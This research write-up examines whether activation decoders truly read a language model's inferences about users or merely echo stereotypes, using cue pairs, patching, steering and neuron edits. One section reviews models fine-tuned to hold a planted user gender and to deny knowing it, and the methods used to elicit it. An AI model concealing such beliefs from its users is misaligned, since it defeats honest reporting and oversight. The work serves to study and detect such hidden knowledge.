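A readout can outperform a words-only baseline only on the 40 pairs where the cue made no difference to the subject model, and Choi and colleagues' filter would remove most pairs like these. Conflict cases, where the model's belief contradicts the stereotype, would add more room to outperform the baseline.

A text reader can also improve by learning from other pairs, for instance that hints about jobs affect this subject model's beliefs but hints about hobbies don't. The floor should therefore come from a text reader trained on the subject model's revealed beliefs, using the same training pairs as the decoder.

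## How can a repeated stereotype be told apart from the model's own inference?

A decoder that beats the text floor may still get some of its correct answers by repeating a stereotype. If the subject model treats a user who mentions kimchi as Korean, "South Korea" is the correct readout whether the decoder read that inference from the model or made its own from the word "kimchi". The outputs would differ only when the model's inference conflicts with the stereotype, such as when the model sends the same user to an American motor vehicle office.

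### How an echo arises

To repeat a stereotype, a decoder has to detect the cue in the activations and associate it with a group. Detecting the cue is often easy, and Activation Oracles are even trained to do it, because most of their training examples require them to produce the text around the saved activations.

The association comes from the decoder's own general knowledge. Choi and colleagues start their decoder as a copy of the subject model because their earlier work suggested that models have privileged access to their own representations. This may well help the decoder read the activations, but it also means that the decoder's own guess from "kimchi" will often match the subject model's inference, which makes echoes more accurate and harder to notice.

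Training then does little to discourage echoes, because Choi and colleagues' filter removes most of the conversations in which echoing would give the wrong answer. If the activations represent the cue clearly but the subject model's inference only faintly, the decoder will probably learn to rely on the cue.

An ordinary cue pair can't expose this, because editing the cue changes both the inference and the echo. Suppose that the decoder's shift $\Delta$ between the two versions is a mixture of $\Delta_b$, the shift in the revealed belief, and $\Delta_s$, the shift in what the decoder would guess from the cue alone:

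$$\Delta = w\,\Delta_b + (1-w)\,\Delta_s$$

A decoder that only reads the belief has $w=1$, and one that only echoes the stereotype has $w=0$. If the technician's vocabulary in the wifi example makes $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_s$ both 0.45, then $\Delta$ is 0.45 whatever $w$ is. If $\Delta_b$ is only 0.05 and $\Delta_s$ is still 0.45, the decoder with $w=1$ shifts by 0.05 and the one with $w=0$ shifts by 0.45. Real decoders may not combine the two this simply, but any test for echo needs conversations where $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_s$ differ.

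### Measuring the echo rate

Consider an invented example with 100 conversations, all containing a cue stereotypically associated with women, such as a new sewing machine. The subject model's replies to follow-up requests treat the user as a woman in 70 of them and as a man in the other 30. Two decoders read the activations and answer "female" or "male". The table compares them with a rule that always answers "female":

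| | Decoder A | Decoder B | Always "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Female" outputs in the 70 where the model treats the user as a woman | 68 | 63 | 70 |
| "Female" outputs in the 30 where the model treats the user as a man | 27 | 6 | 30 |
| Accuracy on all 100 | 71% | 87% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the 70 that pass a filter for the intended label | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Echo rate | 90% | 20% | 100% |

The *echo rate* is the share of conflict cases in which the decoder outputs the stereotype. For decoder A, it is 27/30, or 90%. Decoder A is barely more accurate overall than the rule that ignores the activations, but it looks better than decoder B on the 70 filtered conversations, so a researcher who kept only those would choose the wrong decoder.

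A low echo rate isn't enough by itself, since a decoder that never outputs "female" has an echo rate of zero. A more informative measure is the share of "female" outputs in the 70 conversations where "female" is correct, minus the echo rate. This difference is 7 percentage points for decoder A and 70 for decoder B.

Some of the wrong "female" outputs may also have nothing to do with the cue. Suppose decoder A outputs "female" in 80% of conversations where there is no cue and the model treats the user as a man. Then most of its 90% rate comes from a general lean towards "female", and the sewing machine adds only about 10 points. This is another reason to include versions without a cue.

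Mistakes in recording the revealed belief also inflate the echo rate. If the judge wrongly recorded "man" in 5 of the 30 conflict cases, even a perfect decoder would output "female" in those 5 and have an echo rate of 17%. Measurement error could therefore account for most of decoder B's 20%, but not most of decoder A's 90%. Sampling error matters less, since the standard error with 30 conflict cases is about 5 points for decoder A and 7 for decoder B.

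### Does the PRISM result rule out echo?

The closest evidence from real conversations is the PRISM result for gender. Choi and colleagues' 8B decoder matched the revealed belief 73% of the time and the survey answer 61% of the time. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the survey answers did. Choi and colleagues consider this important because researchers commonly train probes on true attributes to find out what a model believes.

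We treat gender as having two values and assume that both figures describe the same conversations. When the belief and the truth agree, the decoder matches both or neither, so the 12-point gap must come from conversations where they differ. If they differ in 30% of conversations, for example, the decoder matched the belief in 21% of all conversations and the truth in 9%.

This is good evidence that the decoder's errors resemble the model's errors, so it isn't simply a noisy detector of the user's true gender. However, a decoder that only repeated stereotypes would produce the same pattern, because real users often depart from stereotypes, while a language model's guesses about them tend to follow stereotypes. Suppose the gender stereotypically associated with a conversation's topic matches the user's true gender 61% of the time and the model's belief 73% of the time. A decoder that always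 outputs the stereotype would then get exactly the published scores.

The comparison with the probe has the same weakness. A probe trained on survey answers learns whatever predicts users' true gender, so a decoder that repeats stereotypes could easily beat it at predicting a stereotyped belief.

To rule out the possibility that the decoder is only repeating a stereotype, a researcher could have another copy of Llama guess the writer's gender from the text of each PRISM conversation, then look at the conversations where this guess differs from the revealed belief. If the decoder matches the belief in most of them, it is using information that the text-only guess doesn't capture. Choi and colleagues have released their datasets and decoders, so this experiment would be fairly easy to run.

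### How can a researcher create conflict cases?

Waiting for conflict cases to turn up in real conversations is inefficient, and it is possible to construct them deliberately. The main options differ in how easily a decoder could pass by understanding the text well, without reading the subject model's belief:

| Conflict case | Example | Could a text-only reader pass? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
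| A stated attribute contradicts the cue | A user says he is a man and then discusses sewing | Usually, by repeating the statement | Neplenbroek and colleagues ran it on probes |
| The cue belongs to someone else | A user buys a sewing machine for a friend | Often, by working out whose it is | A possible design for user attributes |
| The subject model ignores the cue | A first name that doesn't affect the replies | Only by learning this model's habits | *It's How You Ask* ran a version on probes |
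| Two models process the same text with different beliefs | One model assumes that users are women and the other that they are men | No | Several studies ran it with planted beliefs |

One test is to have the user state an attribute that contradicts a stereotyped cue. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' version of this test, the probes' readings moved towards the stereotype much more than the models' answers did. A verbalizer could be tested on the same conversations. If it outputs "female" for a self-described man whom the subject model treats as a man, it has failed.

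If a decoder outputs "male" for a user who wrote "I'm a man", it may only have recovered those words from the activations. The most useful conversations are therefore the ones where the model's answer matches the stereotype instead of the user's statement, as Gemma's answers about gender sometimes did, because a decoder that copies the statement would get them wrong.

One test keeps the suggestive words but changes whom they describe. One version could begin "I've just bought myself a sewing machine" and the other "I've just bought my friend a sewing machine", and both would then ask for a podcast to listen to on the train. Suppose the subject model treats the user as a woman in 70% of its replies to the first version and 52% of its replies to the second. A faithful decoder's probability for "female" should fall by about 18 points, while the probability from a decoder that reacts to "sewing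 machine" should barely change.

The researcher has to measure the subject model's revealed belief before interpreting the result, because the model may itself misidentify the machine's owner. If it treats both users as women, "female" is the correct readout for both.

Neither Choi and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues included this test, but *Retrieval is Enough* ran a similar one on concepts in text. It asked an Activation Oracle whether a passage involved a given concept, such as references to JSON, a common data format. Some passages without the concept were on unrelated subjects, and others were *hard negatives*, such as code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON.

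The oracle's AUC was 0.877 on the full set and 0.756 when all the negatives were hard. The AUC of the paper's own method, which builds a linear direction for each concept, fell less, from 0.892 to 0.856. The paper suggests that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. This seems plausible, although the test covered only ten concepts, with two to eight hard negatives each.

**When the subject model ignores a cue**, a reader with ordinary knowledge of stereotypes makes the wrong prediction. A researcher could measure the revealed belief for a few hundred cues and keep those that strongly affect a text-only reader's guess but not the subject model's replies. Dialect would be a good candidate for OLMo, given Tonneau and colleagues' results.

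The subject model may still have inferred something that the follow-up requests did not reveal. For example, the first names in *It's How You Ask* had no effect on the replies, but a different request might have shown one. Several varied requests reduce the risk of missing an inference but do not eliminate it.

One test is to give the same text to two models that hold different beliefs about the user. A decoder that is right about both can't be relying on the text alone. This is the most convincing of the four tests, but it requires models whose beliefs are known to differ.

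### What do models with a planted gender show?

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* created such models by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B. One version assumes that every user is a woman, and the other that every user is a man. The main training data were 500 first-person questions on topics like health guidelines and lifestyle, with answers that suited one gender. None of these examples stated the gender, so each model had to infer it from the pattern of answers. Further examples trained the models to deny knowing the user's gender.

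Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can leave an artificially obvious trace in a model's activations. To limit this, the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated chats. They then checked that the models used the planted gender by asking questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depended on the user's gender and nothing in the question revealed it. The original Gemma scored close to chance. The fine-tuned models did far better, about as well as the original did when told the gender. This is a stronger check of the revealed belief than most studies of implied attributes provide.

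A smaller language model, Gemma 3 4B, then had to guess the planted gender from one exchange and the output of an interpretability tool. One tool, the *logit lens*, converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Another, a *sparse autoencoder*, splits the activations into many features that researchers can label. On ordinary questions, both tools generally improved the guesses across the paper's secret-keeping models.

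The most relevant control extracted the same information from the original Gemma. That information didn't help the guesser and sometimes misled it. If the useful words had come only from the text of the questions, the original model's activations should have supplied them too.

The researchers didn't need to read activations from these models. They could also begin the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret is:" and let it continue, or have it write the user's next message. With either method, the guesser identified the gender more than 90% of the time, even on prompts that the models otherwise deflected.

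Karvonen and colleagues' oracle reached its 97% accuracy on prompts like "What gender do you have on file for me?", although it was trained only on activations from the original Gemma. But they asked the oracle which gender "is most likely being referred to", without mentioning the user. An oracle could answer this by detecting that the concept "female" is unusually active, even if it couldn't tell a female user from a female friend. They chose this wording over another because it worked better on separate validation prompts.

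*Retrieval is Enough* later compared three methods on the same models. Its own method, HARP, has a language model write short contrasting sentences about gender and uses the difference in their activations as a gender direction. It then subtracts the original Gemma's activations from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompt, at words like "I" and "my", and checks which way the result points. The average accuracies over two types of prompt were:

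| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HARP | 0.94 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.91 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.72 |

The oracle did better than HARP on prompts that asked about the user directly, but worse on general questions whose answers depend on gender. The comparison may understate the oracle's ability because the activations came from layer 31, about three-quarters of the way through Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues had found that their oracle identified these models' secrets less well at that depth than halfway through.

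HARP's subtraction is an appealing defence against echo because it removes whatever both models compute in the same way from the text, which would include most traces of the words "sewing machine". But it requires a second model that is nearly identical except for the belief, and no such model is available when an ordinary model infers a user's gender from a mention of a sewing machine.

The planted models also make the task easier in two ways. The belief is the same in every conversation, so a decoder only has to detect a constant bias towards one gender, whereas an inference from a single cue may be much harder to detect. The prompts also contain no stereotype suggesting the other gender, which the decoder could repeat instead of reporting the model's belief. A decoder could therefore score 97% on this test and still have a high echo rate on conversations with cues.

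### Combining planted beliefs with cues

An obvious next step is to give the planted models conversations that contain gender stereotypes. The models are public, and so is Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Gemma 2 9B. A researcher could give both models a message about a new sewing machine and a matching one about a new drill. With invented numbers, the oracle's probability for "female" might be:

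| | Sewing machine | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Model that assumes women | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Model that assumes men | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Switching the model changes the readout by 0.64, and switching the cue changes it by 0.26. If the models' replies show that the cue changes the revealed belief by only 0.04, the other 0.22 is an echo. This oracle would be right in all four cells if it had to choose the more probable gender, so a test that recorded only its choices would not detect the problem.

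Even this design tests a belief that doesn't come from the conversation. To test an actual inference, a researcher could fine-tune a copy of the subject model to reverse a stereotype, for example on chats in which people who mention sewing turn out to be men. If the copy then treats a new user who mentions sewing as a man, a faithful decoder should output "male", while one that only repeats the stereotype would output "female".

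The tests on invented people whose attributes don't suit their names come closest to telling the two apart. Li and colleagues' verbalizer mostly gave the attributes that the names suggested. This is the clearest sign so far that a verbalizer can rely on its own associations when they conflict with the subject model's knowledge, although the tests used fictional people rather than users.

Karvonen and colleagues' results on a similar test suggest some caution in interpreting the failures. Their fine-tuned models usually answered open questions about the invented people correctly, but got only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The activations may therefore not have firmly represented the facts. Before using a reversed stereotype to test a decoder, a researcher should check that the subject model applies it across several kinds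 of request.

### Would a more faithful verbalizer solve the problem?

Echo is one way that verbalizers fill gaps with plausible details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026) lists the decoder's own language-model priors among the possible causes. It tested several verbalizers on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, each stating a patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one finding. The verbalizers read Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token.

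Verbalizers trained to answer questions, including LatentQA and an Activation Oracle, almost always gave a name, and the name was nearly always wrong. The paper's alternative, AVPO, answers questions from a reconstruction of the text.

AVPO first trains the reconstructing model to reproduce the original text. It then samples eight reconstructions for each activation and trains the model to produce the better ones more often. Up to 70% of a reconstruction's score depends on whether another model can use it to answer a question about the gist and one about a detail. The other 30% depends on how well its proper nouns and numbers match the source.

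| | Question-answering verbalizers | AVPO before preference training | AVPO after four rounds | Answering with no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Correct sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |

AVPO invents far fewer names, but mainly by leaving names out, since it rarely recovers the correct one either. The result for sex is more worrying for anyone who wants to read user attributes, because after preference training AVPO identified the patient's sex no better than a model that answered without any text. AVPO could recover the patient's sex before preference training, so the activations did contain that information. The paper suggests that the rewards rarely emphasized demographic details.

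For implied attributes, AVPO's main benefit would be to make some repeated stereotypes visible. Suppose the reconstruction is "I have kimchi jjigae every morning" and the second model answers "South Korea". A developer can see that the reconstruction doesn't mention a nationality, so the answer must have come from the second model's general knowledge. A verbalizer that answers in a single step doesn't provide this check.

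AVPO's training could penalize a correct readout. If the subject model had inferred that the user was Korean and the reconstruction included the word "Korea", the score for proper nouns would count the word as an error. AVPO would also be of little use on the planted models, since a perfect reconstruction of "What gender do you have on file for me?" wouldn't mention a gender.

Preference training might still be useful with a different reward. A researcher could sample several descriptions of the same activations and prefer the one that best helps a separate model predict the subject model's replies to follow-up requests. In a conflict case, "the assistant is treating the user as a man" would then score higher than "the user is a woman who sews". The training data would need many conflict cases, because the two descriptions would otherwise rarely lead to different predictions.

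## Does changing the representation change how the model treats the user?

A decoder can match the revealed belief in every conversation and still describe something that has no effect on the replies. Suppose the subject model infers from "access point" that the user is an expert, but its replies skip the basics only because it imitates the user's vocabulary. The phrase causes both the inference and the style of the replies, so a decoder that reads the inference predicts the replies perfectly, even though erasing the inference would not change them.

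In the 2024 talk with the Rolls-Royce example, Viegas asks how we can be sure that a chatbot's output depends on its user model rather than on simple word associations. To find out, we can change the activations, leave the text alone, and see whether the replies change. Chen and colleagues and Neplenbroek and colleagues did this by steering models with probe weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) also found in *Who's Asking?* that changing the user persona a model responds to affects how readily it refuses harmful requests.

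### Swapping activations within a cue pair

Cue pairs make a gentler edit possible, because each version supplies realistic activations to put into the other. Researchers call this *activation patching*. On the wifi pair, it could work like this:

1. Run the layman's version through the subject model and save the activations at one layer, say layer 10, for the tokens of "What should I try first?"
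2. Run the technician's version, but overwrite its activations at that layer and those tokens with the saved ones. The later layers then compute from the copied activations.
3. Append an unrelated request, such as "How do I find my router's IP address?", sample several replies, and estimate the revealed belief from them.
4. Give the decoder the activations from a later layer, say layer 15, and record its probability for "expert".
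5. Repeat all this in the other direction, copying from the technician's version into the layman's.

If the two fillers contain different numbers of tokens, the researcher can match the tokens of the final question by counting back from the end.

The decoder should read a later layer than the one the researcher edits. If it reads only the activations taken from the layman's version, its input is the same as it would be for the layman, so its answer has to switch regardless of how the subject model uses those activations.

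The choice of tokens matters even more. Copying the representation at "access point" would only copy the cue itself into the other message. In the extreme case, copying the whole filler before the first layer is equivalent to retyping the message, which we already know changes the replies. The final question has the same words in both versions, so any effect of a swap there must come from information that the model carried forward from the cue.

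That information could still be a trace of the vocabulary. A third message can test this, such as "My neighbour fixes networks and tells me the access point drops all the 5 GHz clients". Suppose the model's replies to this message treat the user as a novice. If copying the activations from this message into the layman's version still makes the replies more advanced, the swap is transferring vocabulary rather than a view of the user.

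A useful measure is the share of the original difference that the swap transfers:

$$F=\frac{b(x_{\text{technician}})-b(x_{\text{technician}}\leftarrow x_{\text{layman}})}{b(x_{\text{technician}})-b(x_{\text{layman}})}$$

Here $b$ is the revealed belief in "expert", and the arrow marks the run with copied activations. In an earlier invented example, the belief was 0.70 for the technician and 0.28 for the layman. If the swap lowers 0.70 to 0.49, then $F=0.21/0.42=0.5$. The same formula applies to the decoder's probabilities, which were 0.80 and 0.35. If the swap lowers 0.80 to 0.44, then $F=0.36/0.45=0.8$.

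In this example the readout switches more completely than the replies do. One explanation is that the decoder partly reads something the replies don't depend on. Another is that the swap left the original cue in place. The words "access point" are still in the technician's message, and the model can draw on them directly when it processes the follow-up request and writes its reply. More generally, the possible results are:

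| Replies | Readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Switches | The copied activations carry something that affects both |
| Stay the same | Switches | The decoder reads something unused, or the model still relies on the original cue |
| Switch | Stays the same | The decoder misses what the model uses |
| Stay the same | Stays the same | The relevant information is at other layers or tokens |

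Copying activations in both directions helps separate a real effect from damage to the model. Disturbed activations might make the model's replies simpler, and a judge could mistake these for replies to a novice. Damage seems less likely to make the replies to the layman more advanced. Another good control is to copy activations from a paraphrase of the technician's version, which should change almost nothing.

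Arora and colleagues use paired inputs in a similar way to test whether a *circuit*, a small part of the model, is enough to produce a behaviour on standard tasks such as arithmetic. They replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a paired input and check how much of the original behaviour remains.

### Editing activations until the decoder's answer changes

Choi and colleagues tested their decoders with a different kind of edit. They changed the activations step by step until the decoder gave a chosen answer, then checked whether the subject model's behaviour changed too. They define two measures:

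- *Control* is how often the revealed belief becomes the target value after an edit that uses the decoder to aim for that value.
- *Decoder-control alignment* is how often the decoder's answer and the revealed belief agree on edited activations, whether or not the edit reached its target.

Suppose the goal is to change the model's representation of a user from Swiss to Lebanese. GPT-5.1 first writes five open-ended and five multiple-choice questions, with answers that fit the target. The questions include which country the assistant thinks the user lives in (Lebanon) and which language the model thinks the user speaks (Arabic). The multiple-choice questions must include an option that fits the original value, so that the edit has to move the decoder away from it.

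The edit then maximizes the average log-probability of these answers:

$$J(h)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\log p(r_i\mid q_i,h)$$

where $q_i$ is a question, $r_i$ is its answer, and $p$ is the decoder's probability. This is the same quantity that the decoder's training maximizes, but training changes the decoder's weights and keeps the activations fixed, whereas steering keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations $h$. Pan and colleagues had already used a decoder's loss to control a model, for instance to make it less biased.

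Choi and colleagues edit the activations with 20 gradient steps, using a step size of 0.003, then put them back into the subject model. The user's text stays the same.

They report this experiment for SelfDescribe, the collection of stereotyped self-descriptions, each followed by a request for a Wikipedia infobox. They tried up to ten conversations for each pair of original and target values. For gender, they measured the probability that the model writes the target word after "gender =". For country, occupation and religion, they sampled five continuations and had GPT-4.1-mini judge them.

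The result depended on which layers the decoder read. The decoder that reads every layer of Llama 3.1 8B switched its answer to the target almost immediately, and the subject model's behaviour followed more gradually over the 20 steps. The decoder that reads only layer 15 switched its answer in much the same way, but the subject model's behaviour changed far less. This decoder had poor control and poor alignment for all four attributes.

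The all-layer decoder did well on both measures for gender. For the other attributes, its control was still good but its alignment was worse. To see how that can happen, it helps to look at how Choi and colleagues calculate the two scores. Control is the probability of the target value after the last step. Alignment uses all 20 steps:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20} s_t\cdot d_t$$

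where $s_t$ is the subject model's probability and $d_t$ the decoder's after step $t$. Suppose that the decoder is certain of "Lebanon" from the first step, while the subject model's probability rises evenly from 0.05 to 1.00. Control is then perfect, but alignment is only 0.525, because the decoder was ahead of the behaviour for most of the run.

This score can also be low when the decoder and the subject model agree. If both split their probability equally between Switzerland and Lebanon at every step, the score is at most 0.5. The average gap between their probabilities would be easier to interpret.

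### Why did one decoder steer and the other not?

One possible reason is that the layer-15 edit leaves too much of the original information in place. When a model processes a new token, each layer draws on the same layer's activations for earlier tokens. Editing layer 15 doesn't change the earlier layers' activations for the user's description, so the model can still get the original attribute from them. An edit to all 32 layers changes those activations too, so the model can't get the attribute this way. It also changes 32 times as many numbers, each of which can move by only about 0.06 in 20 steps of 0.003.

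However, another decoder that Choi and colleagues tried makes this explanation less convincing. It reads and edits the *keys* and *values* at every layer, which are lists of numbers the layer computes from each token for later tokens to draw on. If reaching every route were enough, this decoder should have steered well. It read attributes about as accurately as the ordinary decoder, but it couldn't control the subject model's behaviour and was about as bad at steering as the layer-15 decoder.

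Another explanation is that the gradient steps exploit weaknesses in the decoder. They can make it output "Lebanon" through changes that don't represent Lebanon in the subject model. Similarly, tiny changes to a photo of a cat can make an image classifier output "dog" although a person still sees a cat. Poor control may therefore result from an edit that exploited such a weakness, even if the decoder reads ordinary activations correctly.

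Training data also affected reading and control differently:

| Decoder's training data | Reading | Control and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys, filtered | Baseline | Baseline |
| SynthSys, unfiltered | Similar or worse | Almost identical |
| Pan and colleagues' general data | Close to perfect on SelfDescribe | Much worse |

The last row matters most for implied attributes. Choi and colleagues measured both reading and control on SelfDescribe, and the decoder that read these users best was worse at changing how the model treated them. We would expect this if its readings are mostly echoes. Pushing the decoder towards "Lebanon" might then add traces of Lebanese food to the activations without changing whatever determines the model's answer. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, but it shows that a near-perfect reading score is poor evidence of control.

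Even if the edit works here, it only changes the contents of an infobox. Repeating the experiment with a few practical requests, such as where to renew a driver's license, would be a much stronger test of whether the edit changes how the model treats the user.

### Finding the neurons behind an assumption

Another approach starts with the subject model and uses the decoder only afterwards. A *neuron* here is a single number that a layer computes in an intermediate step, and each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has thousands. Arora and colleagues developed a way to find the neurons that contribute most to a particular output and applied it to user attributes in a case study.

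In one of their examples, the user lifts heavy weights at the gym and asks for an infobox, and the model fills in "Male". The method scores each neuron $v$ by how much it contributed to that word:

$$\text{Attr}(v)=v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on message $x$, $m$ is the model's score for the predicted word before it converts scores into probabilities, and the derivative measures how fast $m$ rises as the activation increases. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each additional unit raises the score for "Male" by 0.3, its contribution is 0.6, or 5% of a total score of 12. To make the contributions add up properly, Arora and colleagues calculate the derivative in a simplified copy of the model that replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations that give the same output for that message.

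They then looked for neurons whose contributions differed by gender. They kept a neuron if it separated one gender from the others with an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 and its average contribution for that gender was above 2.5%. This left seven neurons for male users, two for female users and 16 for non-binary users.

Some of these neurons look relevant. One, whose description mentions gender markers, contributed an average of 5.18% when the user was male and 0.98% otherwise, and it separated the two groups perfectly. Another neuron on the male list, in the model's first layer, responds to tokens related to the word "gender". It contributed 4.21% for male users and 3.26% for others. Since "gender" appears in all of these infoboxes, this neuron probably helps the model identify which field it is filling in rather than who the user is. Seven of the 16 neurons for non-binary users have no description.

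Arora and colleagues call the dataset relatively contrived, because they had to make the model state its assumption in order to trace it. They also note that the inferences aren't stored at a fixed token position, which makes them hard to access. Any decoder or swap that uses only a few tokens can therefore miss them. In the wifi pair, the model might store part of its view of the user at the end of the clause about the faulty device, and the swap at the final question would miss that part.

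The case study includes no edits to the gender neurons, so it shows only their estimated contribution. Another experiment by Arora and colleagues shows why editing is worth the effort. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as expected. But editing the group for the general idea of a state didn't change the top answer, although its neurons had also scored highly.

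### Do the decoders follow edits to these neurons?

Choi and colleagues edited user attributes and applied the same kind of tracing to nationality. They traced SelfDescribe conversations in which the model had inferred the same country, then searched the results by hand for the most influential neurons. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

They then changed these neurons only while the model processed the user's self-description, not while it processed the request for an infobox. They set each neuron to between 0.1 and 0.9 times an extreme value for that neuron. Only about one in ten million of its activations on general web text is more extreme than this value. At each fraction, they measured the probability that the model filled in the target country and compared it with the decoder's probability for that country.

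As the edits became stronger, the subject model became more likely to fill in the target country. The decoder's probability followed this change reasonably closely, although its training had included no such edits. Alignment was high for many pairs of original and target country.

The layer-15 decoder did as well here as the all-layer one, which supports the idea that its failure at steering came from the edits rather than from how it reads activations. Gradient steps optimize an edit directly to change the decoder's answer. When a researcher changes neurons instead, the subject model processes the change before the decoder reads the resulting activations, which nobody optimized to influence it.

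This is the best causal evidence so far for a verbalizer of implied user attributes. The user's words stay the same while both the infobox and the readout change, so the decoder isn't only recovering those words. However, the "South Korea" neurons may represent Korea as a topic rather than the user's nationality, which could also explain both changes.

A researcher can separate these possibilities by asking for two infoboxes after the same edit, one about the user and one about a flatmate whose country the message doesn't suggest. If the edit changes only the user's country, the neurons carry information about the user. If it changes both countries, the neurons probably carry the topic. The researcher should also check whether the decoder attributes South Korea to the flatmate.

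### What a successful edit leaves open

An edit can push activations outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour may be poor evidence of how it usually works. Arora and colleagues mention this risk for the common practice of setting activations to zero, and in their main tests they use each neuron's average over a dataset instead. The risk also applies to the strongest nationality edits, which set many neurons close to the most extreme values they ever take. An effect that appears at a strength of 0.1 or 0.2 is therefore more convincing than one that appears only at 0.9.

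Swapping within a cue pair reduces this problem without removing it. The model computed every copied activation, but the combination is new. In the wifi swap, the model receives the end of the layman's message after the middle of the technician's, which no ordinary message would produce.

A researcher can also change an output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, adding a large multiple of a direction to Llama's activations may make it treat a user as an expert, even if the technician's vocabulary normally affects its replies in some other way.

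Cue pairs offer a fairly direct check. Let $d$ be the direction, scaled to length 1. Instead of adding an arbitrary amount of it, the researcher gives the technician's activations exactly as much of $d$ as the layman's have:

$$h'=h_{\text{technician}}-\langle h_{\text{technician}}-h_{\text{layman}},\,d\rangle\,d$$

Everything else in the technician's activations stays the same. In the invented example, swapping the full activations at the final question lowered the revealed belief in "expert" from 0.70 to 0.49. If changing only the amount of $d$ lowers it to 0.51, this direction accounts for nearly all of the effect at those tokens. If it lowers the belief only to 0.68, the model mainly relies on something else there, even if adding more of $d$ steers the model well.
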